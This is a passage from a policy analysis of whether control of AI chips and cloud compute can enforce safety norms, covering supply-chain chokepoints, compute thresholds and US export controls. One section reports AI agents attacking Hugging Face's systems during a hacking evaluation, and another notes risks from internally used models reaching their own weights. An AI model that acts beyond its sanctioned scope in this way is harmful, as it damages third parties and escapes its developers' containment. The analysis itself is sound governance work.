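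Replacing TSMC would be slow. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors in July that developing a new process, building the factories and reaching high-volume production now takes five to seven years (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). Wei has an interest in discouraging competitors, but the company's spending suggests he is right about the difficulty. TSMC planned capital expenditure of $60 billion to $64 billion for 2026, up from about $44 billion in 2022. A rival would have to invest on a similar scale for years before it knew whether its process worked well enough to attract customers.

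Newcomers may even end up relying on TSMC. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese-language account of TSMC's October investor call, reports that Terafab, Elon Musk's chip factory project, has discussed sharing capacity with TSMC. It also reports that TSMC's Wei insists the company would have to operate any plant involved.

Once the processor and memory stacks are made, a packager mounts them side by side on a base with extremely fine wiring, because an accelerator needs them very close together. A lithography machine can print an area of at most about 26 by 33 millimetres in one exposure, and TSMC already mass-produces packages five times that size. Wei told investors he thought no other company could do this. TSMC is also developing packages nine and 14 times that limit.

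Wei's claim covers only the largest packages. Specialist firms such as ASE and Amkor also package chips. A designer could use smaller packages and connect more of them, but would lose some speed. Packaging is cheaper to expand than chip production. TSMC allocated 10 to 20 per cent of its 2026 capital budget to packaging, testing, mask making and other items combined, compared with 70 to 80 per cent for advanced processes.

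### The memory shortage

SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, and the American company Micron make almost all high-bandwidth memory. They build it by stacking layers of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. In 2022, Samsung had 44 per cent of the DRAM market, SK Hynix 27 and Micron 22, according to Verfassungsblog. These shares are a poor guide to the high-bandwidth memory market, where SK Hynix took an early lead.

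Accelerator designers have no good substitute for high-bandwidth memory. According to TrendForce, high-end AI chips still rely on it, while mid-range products mostly use the slower memory found in graphics cards. In October 2025, TrendForce forecast that consumption of high-bandwidth memory would rise by 70 per cent in 2026. Memory supply can also delay a new accelerator. TrendForce expected Nvidia to begin shipping Rubin only around the third quarter of 2026, once memory makers had started supplying the new type it uses.

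By mid-2026 the shortage had spread well beyond AI. In GfxSpeak's *JPR releases its Q2’26 Market Watch* (2026), the analyst Jon Peddie describes a global memory crisis that had sharply raised component prices. He blames suppliers' positioning, artificial jumps in demand and local market conditions.

A shortage of this kind is a bottleneck, which makes every buyer wait longer or pay more. It is not a chokepoint, where someone can decide which buyers go without. The shortage does make a threat to refuse a sale more serious, because a developer turned away by one memory maker would find that the other two had already sold most of their output. But this leverage is temporary, because high prices give all three companies a reason to expand production.

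### Chip designers and cloud companies

Design costs have risen since the estimates Hooker cited in 2020, but designing an accelerator is still far cheaper than building a leading-edge factory to make it. Nvidia's position depends less on design costs than on its chips' advantage over the alternatives and on software lock-in, which is weakest for the largest customers.

Most accelerators go to a few very large companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. To compare different chips, Epoch converts each one into a number of H100s based on its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as about 2.3 million H100s in *AI Chip Sales*. The 71 per cent is approximate because the method ignores differences in memory and software, and the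 data omit some owners.

Ownership is still less concentrated than the earlier stages of the supply chain. If the five companies had equal shares, they would add only about 1,000 to the Herfindahl index. Aguirre estimated an index of 1,750 to 1,936 for cloud service rentals in general.

Each cloud company has a weaker position individually, but cloud companies are much closer to the user. Jason Matheny, of the research organisation RAND, proposed that they screen their customers and the processes those customers run, according to the United States Studies Centre. They can also end a customer's access immediately, which a chip seller cannot do. But several of them develop frontier models themselves, so they would be screening their own work.

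A developer that loses its cloud provider may also find capacity elsewhere. Epoch AI argues that the top frontier laboratories probably use less than half of all AI compute, though their share may grow substantially within a few years. For now, a regulator that relied on the cloud would have to involve many providers, including some that no frontier developer currently uses.

The table applies the four conditions to each stage.

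| Stage | Few suppliers | No close substitute | Slow to replace | Legal reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | Yes: only ASML | Yes | Yes: Nikon tried and gave up | Netherlands; US in part |
| Leading-edge production | Yes: mostly TSMC | Mostly: Samsung makes some AI chips | Yes: five to seven years for a new process | Taiwan; US in part |
| Advanced packaging | For the largest packages | Partly: smaller packages are possible | Probably faster than production | Taiwan; others for rival packagers |
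| High-bandwidth memory | Yes: three firms | Yes, for frontier training | Yes: new factories and difficult stacking | South Korea; US for Micron |
| Accelerator design | Nvidia leads, with several rivals | No, for large buyers | Two to three years for a new chip, plus software | US for most designers |
| Cloud computing | Five firms own about 71% | No: developers can switch provider | Slow to build, but quick to switch | US for the five largest |

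EUV lithography meets all four conditions, and leading-edge production comes close. Memory meets them too, but using it as a lever would require South Korea and the United States to act together. Nvidia, which Suleyman called a chokepoint in 2023, is less of one than its suppliers, because its largest customers have alternatives and its suppliers' customers mostly do not.

No single government has direct authority over the whole chain. The Netherlands, Taiwan or South Korea could interrupt it alone, but all three and the United States would have to cooperate to keep a promise that compliant developers would continue to receive chips. The US claims authority over some foreign production that uses American technology, but it still needs allies.

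### What custom chips change

The largest cloud companies increasingly design their own accelerators. TrendForce (2026) forecasts that 27.8 per cent of AI servers shipped in 2026 will have custom chips and 69.7 per cent will have GPUs, and that the custom share will reach nearly 40 per cent by 2030. These shares are based on the number of servers, not their computing power, but Epoch AI estimates that Google had more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of its custom chips, called TPUs. Meta and Microsoft, however, produce far fewer of their own chips than Google and Amazon do.

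Google has also begun to sell TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic, so a norm enforced through chip sellers would have to cover Google as well as Nvidia.

Most custom chips still depend on the same manufacturers as GPUs. Google pays partners such as Broadcom for its TPUs, and Broadcom is a TSMC customer. TPUs and Trainium also need memory from the same three firms that supply GPU makers. If three designers' market shares changed from 85, 10 and 5 per cent to 55, 30 and 15, the Herfindahl index of concentration in design would fall from 7,350 to 4,150. If one foundry made all three companies' chips, the index for foundries would stay at 10,000. As custom chips spread, more of the power to refuse supply therefore lies with foundries and memory makers.

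Those firms know less than Nvidia or a cloud company about who will end up using a chip. TSMC says it plans capacity with its customers and with its customers' customers, who are mainly cloud providers. It can probably tell which design a wafer is for and roughly how many chips a cloud company wants, but it has no obvious way to learn which developer will rent them or what model that developer will train. A memory maker probably knows even less, since its components could go into any of a designer's products.

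This makes it hard for a foundry to punish a single developer by refusing to make chips. If TSMC stopped making TPUs because one of Google's customers had broken a safety rule, every other TPU user would suffer, including developers who had complied. To single out the offender, TSMC would need information from Google, and Google would have to cut off the offender's access to existing TPUs. If Google cooperated that much, it could enforce the rule itself, so TSMC's power would matter mainly if Google refused.

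Samsung makes Nvidia's Groq chip, so some AI work can bypass TSMC. Each chip has 500 megabytes of fast on-chip memory, and a full rack has up to 128 gigabytes, too little even for a model with 70 billion 16-bit weights. Nvidia therefore pairs the Groq racks with Rubin systems, which do the work that needs more memory. This might make inference less dependent on TSMC, but it doesn't provide a way to train a frontier model without large accelerators.

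### The cost of depending on Taiwan

The concentration that gives governments leverage also means that an earthquake, a blockade or a war could halt most production of advanced AI chips. Existing data centres would still run models, but developers would be unable to expand or replace failed hardware. The companies that already owned the most chips would gain an advantage, whether or not they followed safety norms. Governments could no longer penalise developers by withholding new chips, because compliant developers would not be receiving any either.

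TSMC is expanding production abroad but plans to build most of its new plants in Taiwan. It intends to build 13 leading-edge and advanced packaging plants there over the next several years and another five or six in other countries, according to 张. Its second Arizona factory should begin volume production in the third quarter of 2027. Its planned investment in Arizona now totals $265 billion, and it is also preparing a 3-nanometre factory in Japan.

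These foreign factories reduce the danger from a disaster in Taiwan, but they don't give buyers another supplier, because TSMC runs them all. The US government can also regulate a plant in Arizona more easily than one in Taiwan. The main cost is to TSMC's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, which the company expects its overseas expansion to lower by two to three percentage points at first and by three to four later. On its third-quarter revenue of $46.7 billion, two to three points would be $0.9 billion to $1.4 billion a quarter.

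TSMC's foreign factories would not protect the industry against a company-wide problem at TSMC, such as a serious flaw in a new process. Only a second company at the leading edge could do that, and it would also give developers another supplier. How much leverage the United States lost would depend on where that company was based. If Intel caught up, US law would still apply to both suppliers, but the United States could not enforce its rules on a Chinese foundry.

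## Which safety norms control of chips can reach

If their governments ordered it, ASML, TSMC and the memory makers could stop almost any developer from getting new accelerators. A government could use the threat of a cutoff to enforce a safety norm, but it would also need to find out who has broken the norm.

### Four properties and three uses

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because few firms supply it. A large AI cluster is hard to hide, since 20,000 H100s and their servers draw more than 25 megawatts even before cooling. Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, whereas nobody can take back a published algorithm. An inspector can count chips and look up their speed. The first three properties belong to the hardware itself, so they would remain even if new chipmakers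 made supply less concentrated.

An operator could hide a data centre by building it underground or inside another industrial site. Finding a data centre also does not reveal which models run there, and most large ones do plenty of work unrelated to AI.

The paper describes three uses for these properties: visibility, allocation and enforcement. Visibility means knowing who is developing and using advanced AI, which governments could learn by keeping an international register of chips or by making cloud companies report their largest customers. Allocation means steering AI by deciding who gets compute, for instance by subsidising research in the public interest. Enforcement means preventing or punishing breaches of a rule. For example, a cloud company could demand the results of a safety audit before renting out a very large cluster. The paper offers 12 such mechanisms as illustrations, and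 its 19 authors disagree about which would be desirable.

Sastry and colleagues argue for regulating AI development because governments are badly placed to police how a model is used once copies have spread. They conclude that rules on deployment alone cannot prevent the worst harms, and that compute is the easiest part of development to track.

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that controls on data-centre chips would miss some misuse. Researchers needed only $200 and one GPU to strip the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, a model whose weights Meta had published, and no control over data-centre chips could have prevented that. Reports to a regulator could also leak trade secrets, and a central authority over compute could abuse its power. Sastry and colleagues therefore want governments to leave consumer hardware alone and control only AI chips for data centres, which they estimate made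 up fewer than one in 400,000 of the chips produced in 2022. They also want governments to review the controls at least once a year and use them only against harms too large to compensate afterwards.

### What an enforcer has to observe

Safety norms differ in what an enforcer must know to establish that someone has broken them. The table orders them by how much of this it can learn from the hardware.

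| What the enforcer must observe | Example of a norm | Who is best placed to know | What chips reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds chips, where and how many | No sales to a barred buyer | Chip sellers, data-centre inspectors | A great deal |
| How large a training run is | Report every run above 10²⁶ operations | The developer and its cloud company | An upper limit, and sometimes a good estimate |
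| What is being trained | No models built to design pathogens | The developer | Little |
| Whether the developer tested the model | Test for dangerous capabilities before release | The developer and its auditors | Almost nothing |
| How the model behaves in use | No help with cyberattacks | The developer, users and victims | Almost nothing |

Hardware reveals little about the content of a computation because a chip receives only a long sequence of very simple instructions, as Sastry and colleagues explain. A matrix multiplication looks much the same whether the numbers represent poems or proteins. The operator of a data centre can often tell training from inference, because a cluster that serves customers exchanges constant traffic with the internet while a training cluster mostly reads data stored nearby. This helps the operator judge the size of a run but doesn't show what the run is about.

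However, control of chips can be used to punish breaches that it can't detect. A developer that needs more chips will suffer if its supply is cut off, whatever norm it broke. The evidence in these cases has to come from an auditor, a whistleblower or a victim.

### A barred buyer and a hidden training run

Rules about who may hold chips are the easiest to enforce, because a violation means that someone has a physical object they are not allowed to have. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with conspiring to smuggle about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia-equipped servers to China. According to The Next Web's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says smuggled data centres are a dead end* (2026), the alleged scheme involved using heat guns to swap serial numbers and setting up dummy servers to fool auditors. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. The alleged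 scale suggests that enforcement has large gaps, but smugglers need such deceptions only because inspectors can check serial numbers and count machines.

The Chinese buyers in this case were subject to a rule that denied them chips, but a safety regime would also bar any developer that lost its right to chips by breaking the regime's rules, and the regime would then face the same smugglers.

It is harder to catch a developer that trains a very large model without declaring it. On H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million chip-hours, or roughly 32,500 chips for 90 days. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so a developer that rents its chips leaves a record of this use.

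Those bills are better evidence that a customer did not train a model above the threshold than that it did. A customer that rented a million chip-hours could not have reached 4 per cent of the threshold, even with the chips at full speed. One that rented 70 million might have trained a large model or might have used the chips to answer users' questions. A developer could also split the run between five cloud companies, each of which would see only 14 million chip-hours, so a regulator would have to combine the bills from all five.

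Rules that require cloud companies to check their customers' identities may not catch a customer that splits its compute purchases among several companies, because these rules tend to have their own thresholds. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* points out that SB 1047, a California bill, would have required checks only on customers using enough compute to train a model covered by the bill. A customer that bought less than that from each company would have avoided the checks.

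When a developer controls its own data centres, a regulator can't tell from the number of chips whether it has carried out an undeclared training run. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, at 40 per cent of peak, can perform about 1.25×10²⁷ operations in a year, enough to pass the threshold 12 times. A regulator that knows about the cluster therefore knows that such a run was possible, but a company with millions of users can always say that it used the chips to serve them. Chip records are therefore most useful against a developer with no large business that could account for its chips. For the biggest companies, a regulator would need honest reports, inspections or technical checks on the training run itself.

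### Thresholds as stand-ins for risk

Regulators measure the size of training runs, which is harmless in itself, because they expect larger runs to produce more capable models, and more capable models to be more dangerous. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

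Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the fullest defence of this approach. A developer can estimate a run's compute before it begins, when there is no model to test. The figure is easy to calculate, and a cloud company can help verify it without revealing how the model works. A developer can't easily cheat by using less compute, because the same methods would then produce a weaker model. A threshold also spares small companies, because large runs are expensive.

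Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, replies that the link between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast to support a fixed threshold. No government had explained why it chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶. Some harms, such as toxic text and leaks of memorised private data, increase with scale but already occurred in models far below either threshold. She also warns that the rules leave much unspecified about how to count operations, which gives developers room to manipulate the total.

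Hooker's most striking evidence is that small models often beat much larger ones. For example, Aya 23 8B easily outperformed BLOOM 176B with only 4.5 per cent as many weights. But training compute also depends on how much data the developer uses, so a small model trained for a long time can use more compute than a large one trained briefly. Her comparisons are therefore strong evidence against judging models by size, but weaker evidence against judging them by training compute. Her broader point still holds, because she also shows that better data and training methods let developers achieve the same performance with less compute.

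Work done after the main training run further weakens the link between training compute and capability. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that this work can improve a model as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute would. A developer that stopped at 9×10²⁵ operations, just under the old US threshold, might end up with a model as capable as one trained with 4.5×10²⁶ or more. Adding the extra operations to the total would not solve this, since fine-tuning, the most common kind of extra training, usually takes only about 1 per cent as much compute as the main run.

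A developer can also use more compute when running the model, for example by letting it reason at length before it answers. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this threatens the whole strategy, because a model below the threshold could perform like one above it. A rule that also counted inference would depend on how each customer used the model, which brings back the problem of observing use. But the paper also notes that someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the usual inference compute might not be able to put most of it to good use.

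*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds distillation to the list of loopholes. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one and gets comparable abilities with much less compute.

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy, so they argue that a threshold should serve only as an initial filter. A regulator would use it to choose which models to examine, and the examination would determine what the developer must do. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends thresholds similarly, arguing that the most advanced language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute.

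This reply addresses only half of Hooker's criticism. When a harmless model crosses the threshold, its developer has to run an unnecessary evaluation, which is tolerable. But nobody examines a dangerous model that stays below the threshold, even if the threshold is meant only as a filter. Heim and Koessler concede that some low-compute models could pose significant risks and leave them partly to other laws. The 2023 US executive order addressed some of these models by setting a threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousand times lower than its general threshold.

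How much the errors matter also depends on what a threshold triggers. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) says that regulators should not use compute to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes doing so, with an international pause on training above a set amount of compute. It argues that tests can find only the dangers that testers think of, so a cruder limit is safer. This is reasonable for anyone who thinks that a single failure could be catastrophic, but a pause makes every mistake in the threshold much more serious.

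A fixed threshold also covers more developers each year as compute becomes cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10²⁶. Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts to cover a set percentage of each year's models, combined with an index of several measures of risk. That would keep the number of covered models manageable. But it would lose one of the main advantages of using compute, that developers can tell before a training run whether the rule will apply to them, because the answer would depend on what their rivals had trained.

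### A developer that skips its tests

If a developer bought its chips legally, declared its training run and then released the model without testing it for dangerous capabilities, the chip records would show nothing wrong.

Testing a model takes too little compute to be noticeable in a developer's total use. A model with a trillion weights performs about two trillion operations for each token, so writing a million test answers of 1,000 tokens each would take about 2×10²¹ operations. A training run of 5×10²⁶ operations uses 250,000 times as much. Even a programme of tests 1,000 times larger would add only 0.4 per cent to that run. A regulator that counted every chip-hour the developer used therefore could not tell whether the tests had taken place or whether they were any good.

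An auditor could check whether a safety norm was broken, and the penalty could be losing access to chips. Sastry and colleagues suggest that cloud companies ask for audit results before allowing a large deployment, and cut off access if a problem emerges. They would leave the decisions to regulators, because cloud companies earn money from the deployments they approve.

Losing access to new chips would hurt a frontier developer quickly. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year. If that pace continued, a developer that started level with its rivals and received no new chips would have half their compute after six months and a quarter after a year. The threat would matter much less to a company content to keep selling its existing model.

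### The break-in at Hugging Face

Chip control can do little about a model's behaviour, as the break-in at Hugging Face shows. In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI attacked the company, which hosts AI models and data, during an evaluation of the agents' hacking abilities.

OpenAI held its chips lawfully, so suppliers had no reason to refuse to sell to it. Their delivery records would have been the same whether or not the agents attacked anyone.

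A rule requiring testing would not have prevented the attack either, because the agents carried it out during a test. The norm that mattered was containment, which requires a developer to keep a model under test away from other people's computers. Sastry and colleagues had warned in 2024 that models used only inside an AI company could be especially dangerous, since they might have easier access to private code and data, including their own weights.

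They also describe how hardware owners could respond to an incident. Once investigators have traced an attack to a particular model, a regulator could ask the cloud company to shut the model down at once. This would be valuable if the developer refused to act or could not regain control, but it would come too late to prevent the attack.

### When a government can order the developer directly

A month before the break-in, the US government showed that it could restrict a model without using controls on chips. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company disabled both models for all customers to make sure it complied. The order itself therefore did not require a complete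 shutdown, although some news reports said it did.

The government did not publish the order, but a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic understood the concern to be a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. It said the demonstration it had seen revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and outsiders could not check the government's evidence.

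The order appears to rest on the same body of law as the chip controls. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (2026), a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, four members of Congress said they understood the order to be an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a company privately that it needs an export licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly for semiconductor exports to China, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

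On 26 June the department let named organisations use Mythos 5 again. In a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), it said that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases. On 30 June the department withdrew the licence requirement for both models after 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic then restored worldwide access to Fable 5, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

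This was conditional supply, except that the government withheld customers instead of chips. It worked faster than refusing to sell hardware could have, because a ban on new chips would not have affected a model that was already running. It was also more precise, because Anthropic's other models stayed available. And it addressed how people might use a model, which chips reveal very little about. In *Decision on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*, Kahn (2026) argued that the US now had a licensing regime for frontier AI that it did not want to admit to. If so, that regime does not depend on the chip supply.

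Control of chips helps in three ways even when a government can already give a developer orders. It can help officials discover large projects, so they know which developers to give orders to. It can stop a model from being trained, whereas the Anthropic order applied to models already on sale. And if a developer defies an order, its cloud company can cut off its computing while the courts are still deciding on a fine.

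Chip control matters more where a government can't enforce its orders directly. A foreign developer can ignore an order from the US Commerce Department but may still need Nvidia's chips or an American cloud. Neither orders nor chip control works well once a developer has published its model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies.

The Anthropic case also shows how a direct order can fail as a safety norm. The company said it supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in law. The members of Congress asked what criteria the department had used and whether it had judged other companies' models by the same standard. Developers cannot comply with a standard they have not seen, and a government that used chip controls to enforce its decisions would face the same complaint.

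### Schneider-Joseph's objection

Supporters of chip control often compare chips to uranium. Both are hard to produce, and AI developers need chips just as builders of nuclear weapons need uranium. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, where some of Sastry's co-authors work, points out that each of the sensitive products that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three.

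David Schneider-Joseph, who describes himself as an expert on AI workloads and a leading adviser to the US government on chip export controls, thinks the comparison with uranium fails when it comes to use. In large quantities, uranium is used mainly for bombs and electricity, so inspectors can make sure it goes only to power stations and leave everyone who uses the electricity alone. AI chips are themselves general-purpose, so separating dangerous uses from the rest would require looking at what people do with them. He spent months looking for a technical way to do this while protecting the privacy of nearly everyone else, and concluded that there probably isn't one.

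He thinks some export controls and identity checks on customers are justifiable, but argues that stricter controls are more dangerous. A body that closely controlled the world's compute would hold enormous power, and he fears that an authoritarian government could use that power to make its rule permanent.

One reply is to regulate only very large amounts of compute. Sastry and colleagues estimate that enough cloud compute for a run of 10²⁶ operations cost at least $100 million in 2024, so an identity check at that level would apply to large companies and not to private individuals. Cloud companies could do the checks with information they already have, such as chip type and hours used. Sastry and colleagues also hope for technology that would send a regulator a single bit of information, confirming that a computation followed the rules and revealing nothing else.

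The reply is convincing for norms about the size of training runs, because an enforcer can learn that a customer used 70 million chip-hours without reading anyone's data. It is much weaker for norms about use. The largest clusters also run ordinary people's conversations with chatbots, and exempting home computers does nothing to protect the privacy of those conversations. The single-bit technology, even if it worked, could confirm only rules that someone had managed to express as a calculation, such as "fewer than 10²⁶ operations". A rule like "no help with building weapons" is hard to express that way.

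### Halting production

A government that cannot separate dangerous uses of chips from harmless ones could restrict them all. *Bring “Ban faster SIMD semiconductors” into the Overton window*, an online forum essay, calls for governments to ban or severely regulate faster versions of chips that, like GPUs, apply one instruction to many pieces of data at once. It argues that rules for researchers will always fail because, even if 99 per cent obeyed, the other 1 per cent could build a dangerous system. Making chips requires hundreds of thousands of people and suppliers in many countries, so a blockage at any point would stop production.

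Such a ban would need no information from the lower rows of the table, because inspectors would watch factories and could ignore what anyone did with a chip. The essay claims that the damage to other industries would be small because parallel chips have only a few uses, mainly video games, cryptocurrency and AI. This understates the damage. GPUs were already reconstructing MRI scans in 2008, and AI itself now has many harmless uses, which the ban would disrupt as much as the dangerous ones.

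A ban on faster chips would also leave much of AI development untouched, because factories could make existing designs in larger numbers. A complete halt in production would prevent that, but like a disaster in Taiwan, it would favour the companies that already had the most chips. Better algorithms would still let those companies train more capable models on the same chips every year. As with other forms of denial, no developer could earn more chips by behaving well.

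Sastry and colleagues consider two milder versions. Under a quota, a government would limit how many AI chips factories could make each year. Prices would rise, which would hurt universities and small companies most, and factories would invest less in new capacity. Under a "compute reserve", one or more governments would buy most or all of the leading chips at market prices and release them gradually. Officials might review the evidence every six months and, if AI was advancing too fast, fill only half of each order until the next review.

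A reserve could also turn away buyers it had not vetted, or lend out its stored chips for less risky work while it waited. That would restore the reward for good behaviour that a simple halt removes. But its officials would then need to know which projects were risky, so they would again depend on developers and auditors for information that the chips do not provide.

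## Refusing the sale: what export controls have shown

No government has set up a compute reserve, but since October 2022 the United States has barred companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips. These export controls are the main real-world test of what a government can achieve by withholding chips, though they are meant to protect national security, not to make AI development safer.

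The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the office in the US Commerce Department that runs the controls, justified the first rule on national security and foreign policy grounds, according to JD Supra's *Export Controls on Chips to China*. *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, was blunter and listed strangling the Chinese AI and supercomputing industries as an aim. It also said the controls covered the whole country because the United States could not cut off the military alone, since China makes its best commercial AI available to its armed forces under a policy called military-civil fusion. In November 2026, the Commerce Department again cited threats to national security to justify a new rule, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*.

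A safety regulator would judge buyers differently but would need many of the same abilities. It would have to stop sales by foreign factories, notice when buyers passed chips on, and find out who was using chips in someone else's data centre.

### Licences, foreign-made chips and TPP

An export licence is a government's permission for a particular sale. BIS lists the goods that need one and announces how it will treat applications. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse unless the applicant gives them a strong reason to approve, and under a presumption of approval, they approve unless they have a strong reason to refuse. In case-by-case review, they start with no presumption. For most of the time since 2022, BIS has applied a presumption of denial to sales of advanced AI chips to China.

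Most of these chips never enter the United States, because TSMC makes them in Taiwan. The foreign direct product rule extends US law to goods that foreign companies make with American technology or software. Chip factories everywhere depend on American tools and design software, so the rule covers practically every advanced chip. In 2023 BIS widened it to any buyer that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or another country under a US arms embargo, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023). A Chinese company therefore cannot escape the controls by buying through a foreign subsidiary. A covered chip also stays under US law after a foreign company builds it into a server, according to National Law Review (2026).

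BIS rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the peak number of operations a second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. For the H100's 8-bit arithmetic, that gives

1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

The H100 does half as many operations a second with 16-bit numbers as with 8-bit numbers, so its TPP score is the same either way. TPP leaves out memory speed, which often limits a chatbot more than arithmetic speed does. The H20, a chip Nvidia designed for China to comply with the controls, has far less arithmetic power than the H100 but faster memory.

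### Four years of changing rules

The 2022 rule covered chips that combined high performance with fast links to other chips. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* identifies two mistakes in that design: BIS underestimated what a developer could do with many weaker chips, and it relied too heavily on link speed, which chipmakers could easily reduce. Nvidia did so with the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links, and sold it in China until the rules changed.

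The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* revised the first rule in October 2023. BIS dropped link speed as a test and added performance density, a chip's computing power relative to its size, so that buyers could not switch to more and smaller chips. It also required licences for exports to dozens of other countries, including Saudi Arabia and Vietnam, with a presumption of approval for most of them.

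The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 went much further and required licences worldwide. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) lists 18 allies and partners whose companies could still buy freely. Elsewhere, a customer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) a year without a licence. Most other countries were each limited to a total of 790 million TPP (about 50,000 H100s) for 2025 to 2027. BIS could double a country's limit if its government promised to protect the chips, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025).

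The AI Diffusion Rule was the closest the United States has come to supplying chips conditionally. BIS wanted to give access to buyers and countries that accepted "safety and security mitigations", in the words of Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025). But the conditions mainly concerned the theft and diversion of chips and model weights, so a developer could have met them without testing whether its models were dangerous. The conditions were never tried, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, just before most of its requirements were due to apply.

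Policy on sales to China also changed direction. In April 2025 the government stopped sales of the H20, and in July it said it would allow them again. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the much stronger H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips stayed off limits.

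Tang and Tran (2026) describe the conditions on H200 sales in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*. A seller had to certify that the exports would not materially delay American orders or take factory capacity from American customers, and that shipments to China would stay below half of equivalent shipments to US users. Licensees had to identify the users and prevent unauthorised remote access. The chips also had to pass through an American testing laboratory, which let the government charge a 25 per cent tariff.

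Tang and Tran cite some estimates that the policy would have let Chinese buyers purchase just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make that year. Actual sales fell far short. Huang told shareholders in June that Nvidia had earned nothing from the licences and did not know whether China would let the chips in, according to The Next Web. In November, Nvidia said it had stopped selling licensed H200s, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. An export licence gives the seller's government little influence if the buyer's government prefers domestic chips.

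### The November 2026 rule

Until late 2026, Chinese companies that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could often rent time on them in other countries. CSIS's *Addressing Gaps in U.S. Export Controls* describes an early case in which iFlytek, a Chinese AI company, could rent access to Nvidia's A100 through third parties although the controls barred it from buying the chip. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a legal commentary in the National Law Review, reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand later became top-ten importers of AI chips. It links the growth in their imports to data centres that supplied computing power to China.

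On 16 November 2026, BIS issued an interim final rule on this kind of remote access. It took effect on 19 November, before the public comment period ended. BIS announced the rule four days after Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive amid scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer suspected of diverting chips to China.

The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States if the supplier knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to restricted companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or any of about 20 other countries under US arms embargoes. BIS adds together the capacity of data centres that share work over a network, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting one system across buildings. The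 requirement also applies if a customer from an unrestricted country trains models for a restricted company or supplies models to one, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

A supplier cannot protect itself by asking no questions. "Knowledge" in export law includes awareness that something is highly probable, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes. BIS expects the supplier to find out how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses to answer or cannot, BIS presumes the supplier knows of a forbidden use unless the supplier can resolve the doubt.

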